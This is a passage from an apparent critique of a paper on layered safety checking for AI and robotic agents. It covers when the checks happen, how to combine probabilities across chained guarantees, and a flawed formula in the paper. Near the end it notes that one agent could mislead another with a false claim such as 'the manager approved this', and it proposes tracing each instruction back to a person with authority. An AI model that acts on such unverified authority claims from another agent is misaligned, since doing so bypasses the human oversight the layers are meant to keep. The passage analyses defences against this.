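| Operational | After it observes them, before it moves | Block a visit to a room that is closed for a clinical procedure |
| Functional | While it moves | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

Bensalem and colleagues argue that one layer can't do all of this because the information arrives at different times. Checking the plan can't reveal that a resident will step into the corridor an hour later. This is a good argument for checking at several stages, but it doesn't require three separate programs. They accept that one component could contain all three stages, but object that this would hide the boundaries between them. The argument is also weaker for the shop, which needs to check refunds against its policy and confirm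 that the policy service is working, but has no continuous movement to control.

The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so the layers form a chain. If each guarantee holds in 95% of runs, all three hold in at least 3 × 95% − 200% = 85%, whatever the overlap. A more informative formula multiplies conditional rates:

Pr[safe] = Pr[user] × Pr[operational | user] × Pr[functional | user and operational].

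If the user guarantee holds in 95% of runs, the operational guarantee in 97% of those, and the functional guarantee in 98% of the runs where both hold, the system is safe in 90.3% of runs. Multiplying the rates is exact and doesn't assume independence, because each later rate is calculated only over runs where the earlier guarantees held. Bhardwaj's product would also be exact if it used conditional rates for the later agents.

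Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It starts with the simple lower bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail at once. Suppose all three layers fail in the same 10% of runs. The formula gives 3 × 90% − 200% + 3 × 10% = 100%, although the system is safe in only 90% of runs.

Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments, and their architecture covers only one agent. With several agents, a message from one could mislead another without containing any obviously malicious instruction. Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. In the shop, this layer would stop the reviewer from treating the writer's statement that "the manager approved this" as the manager's approval.
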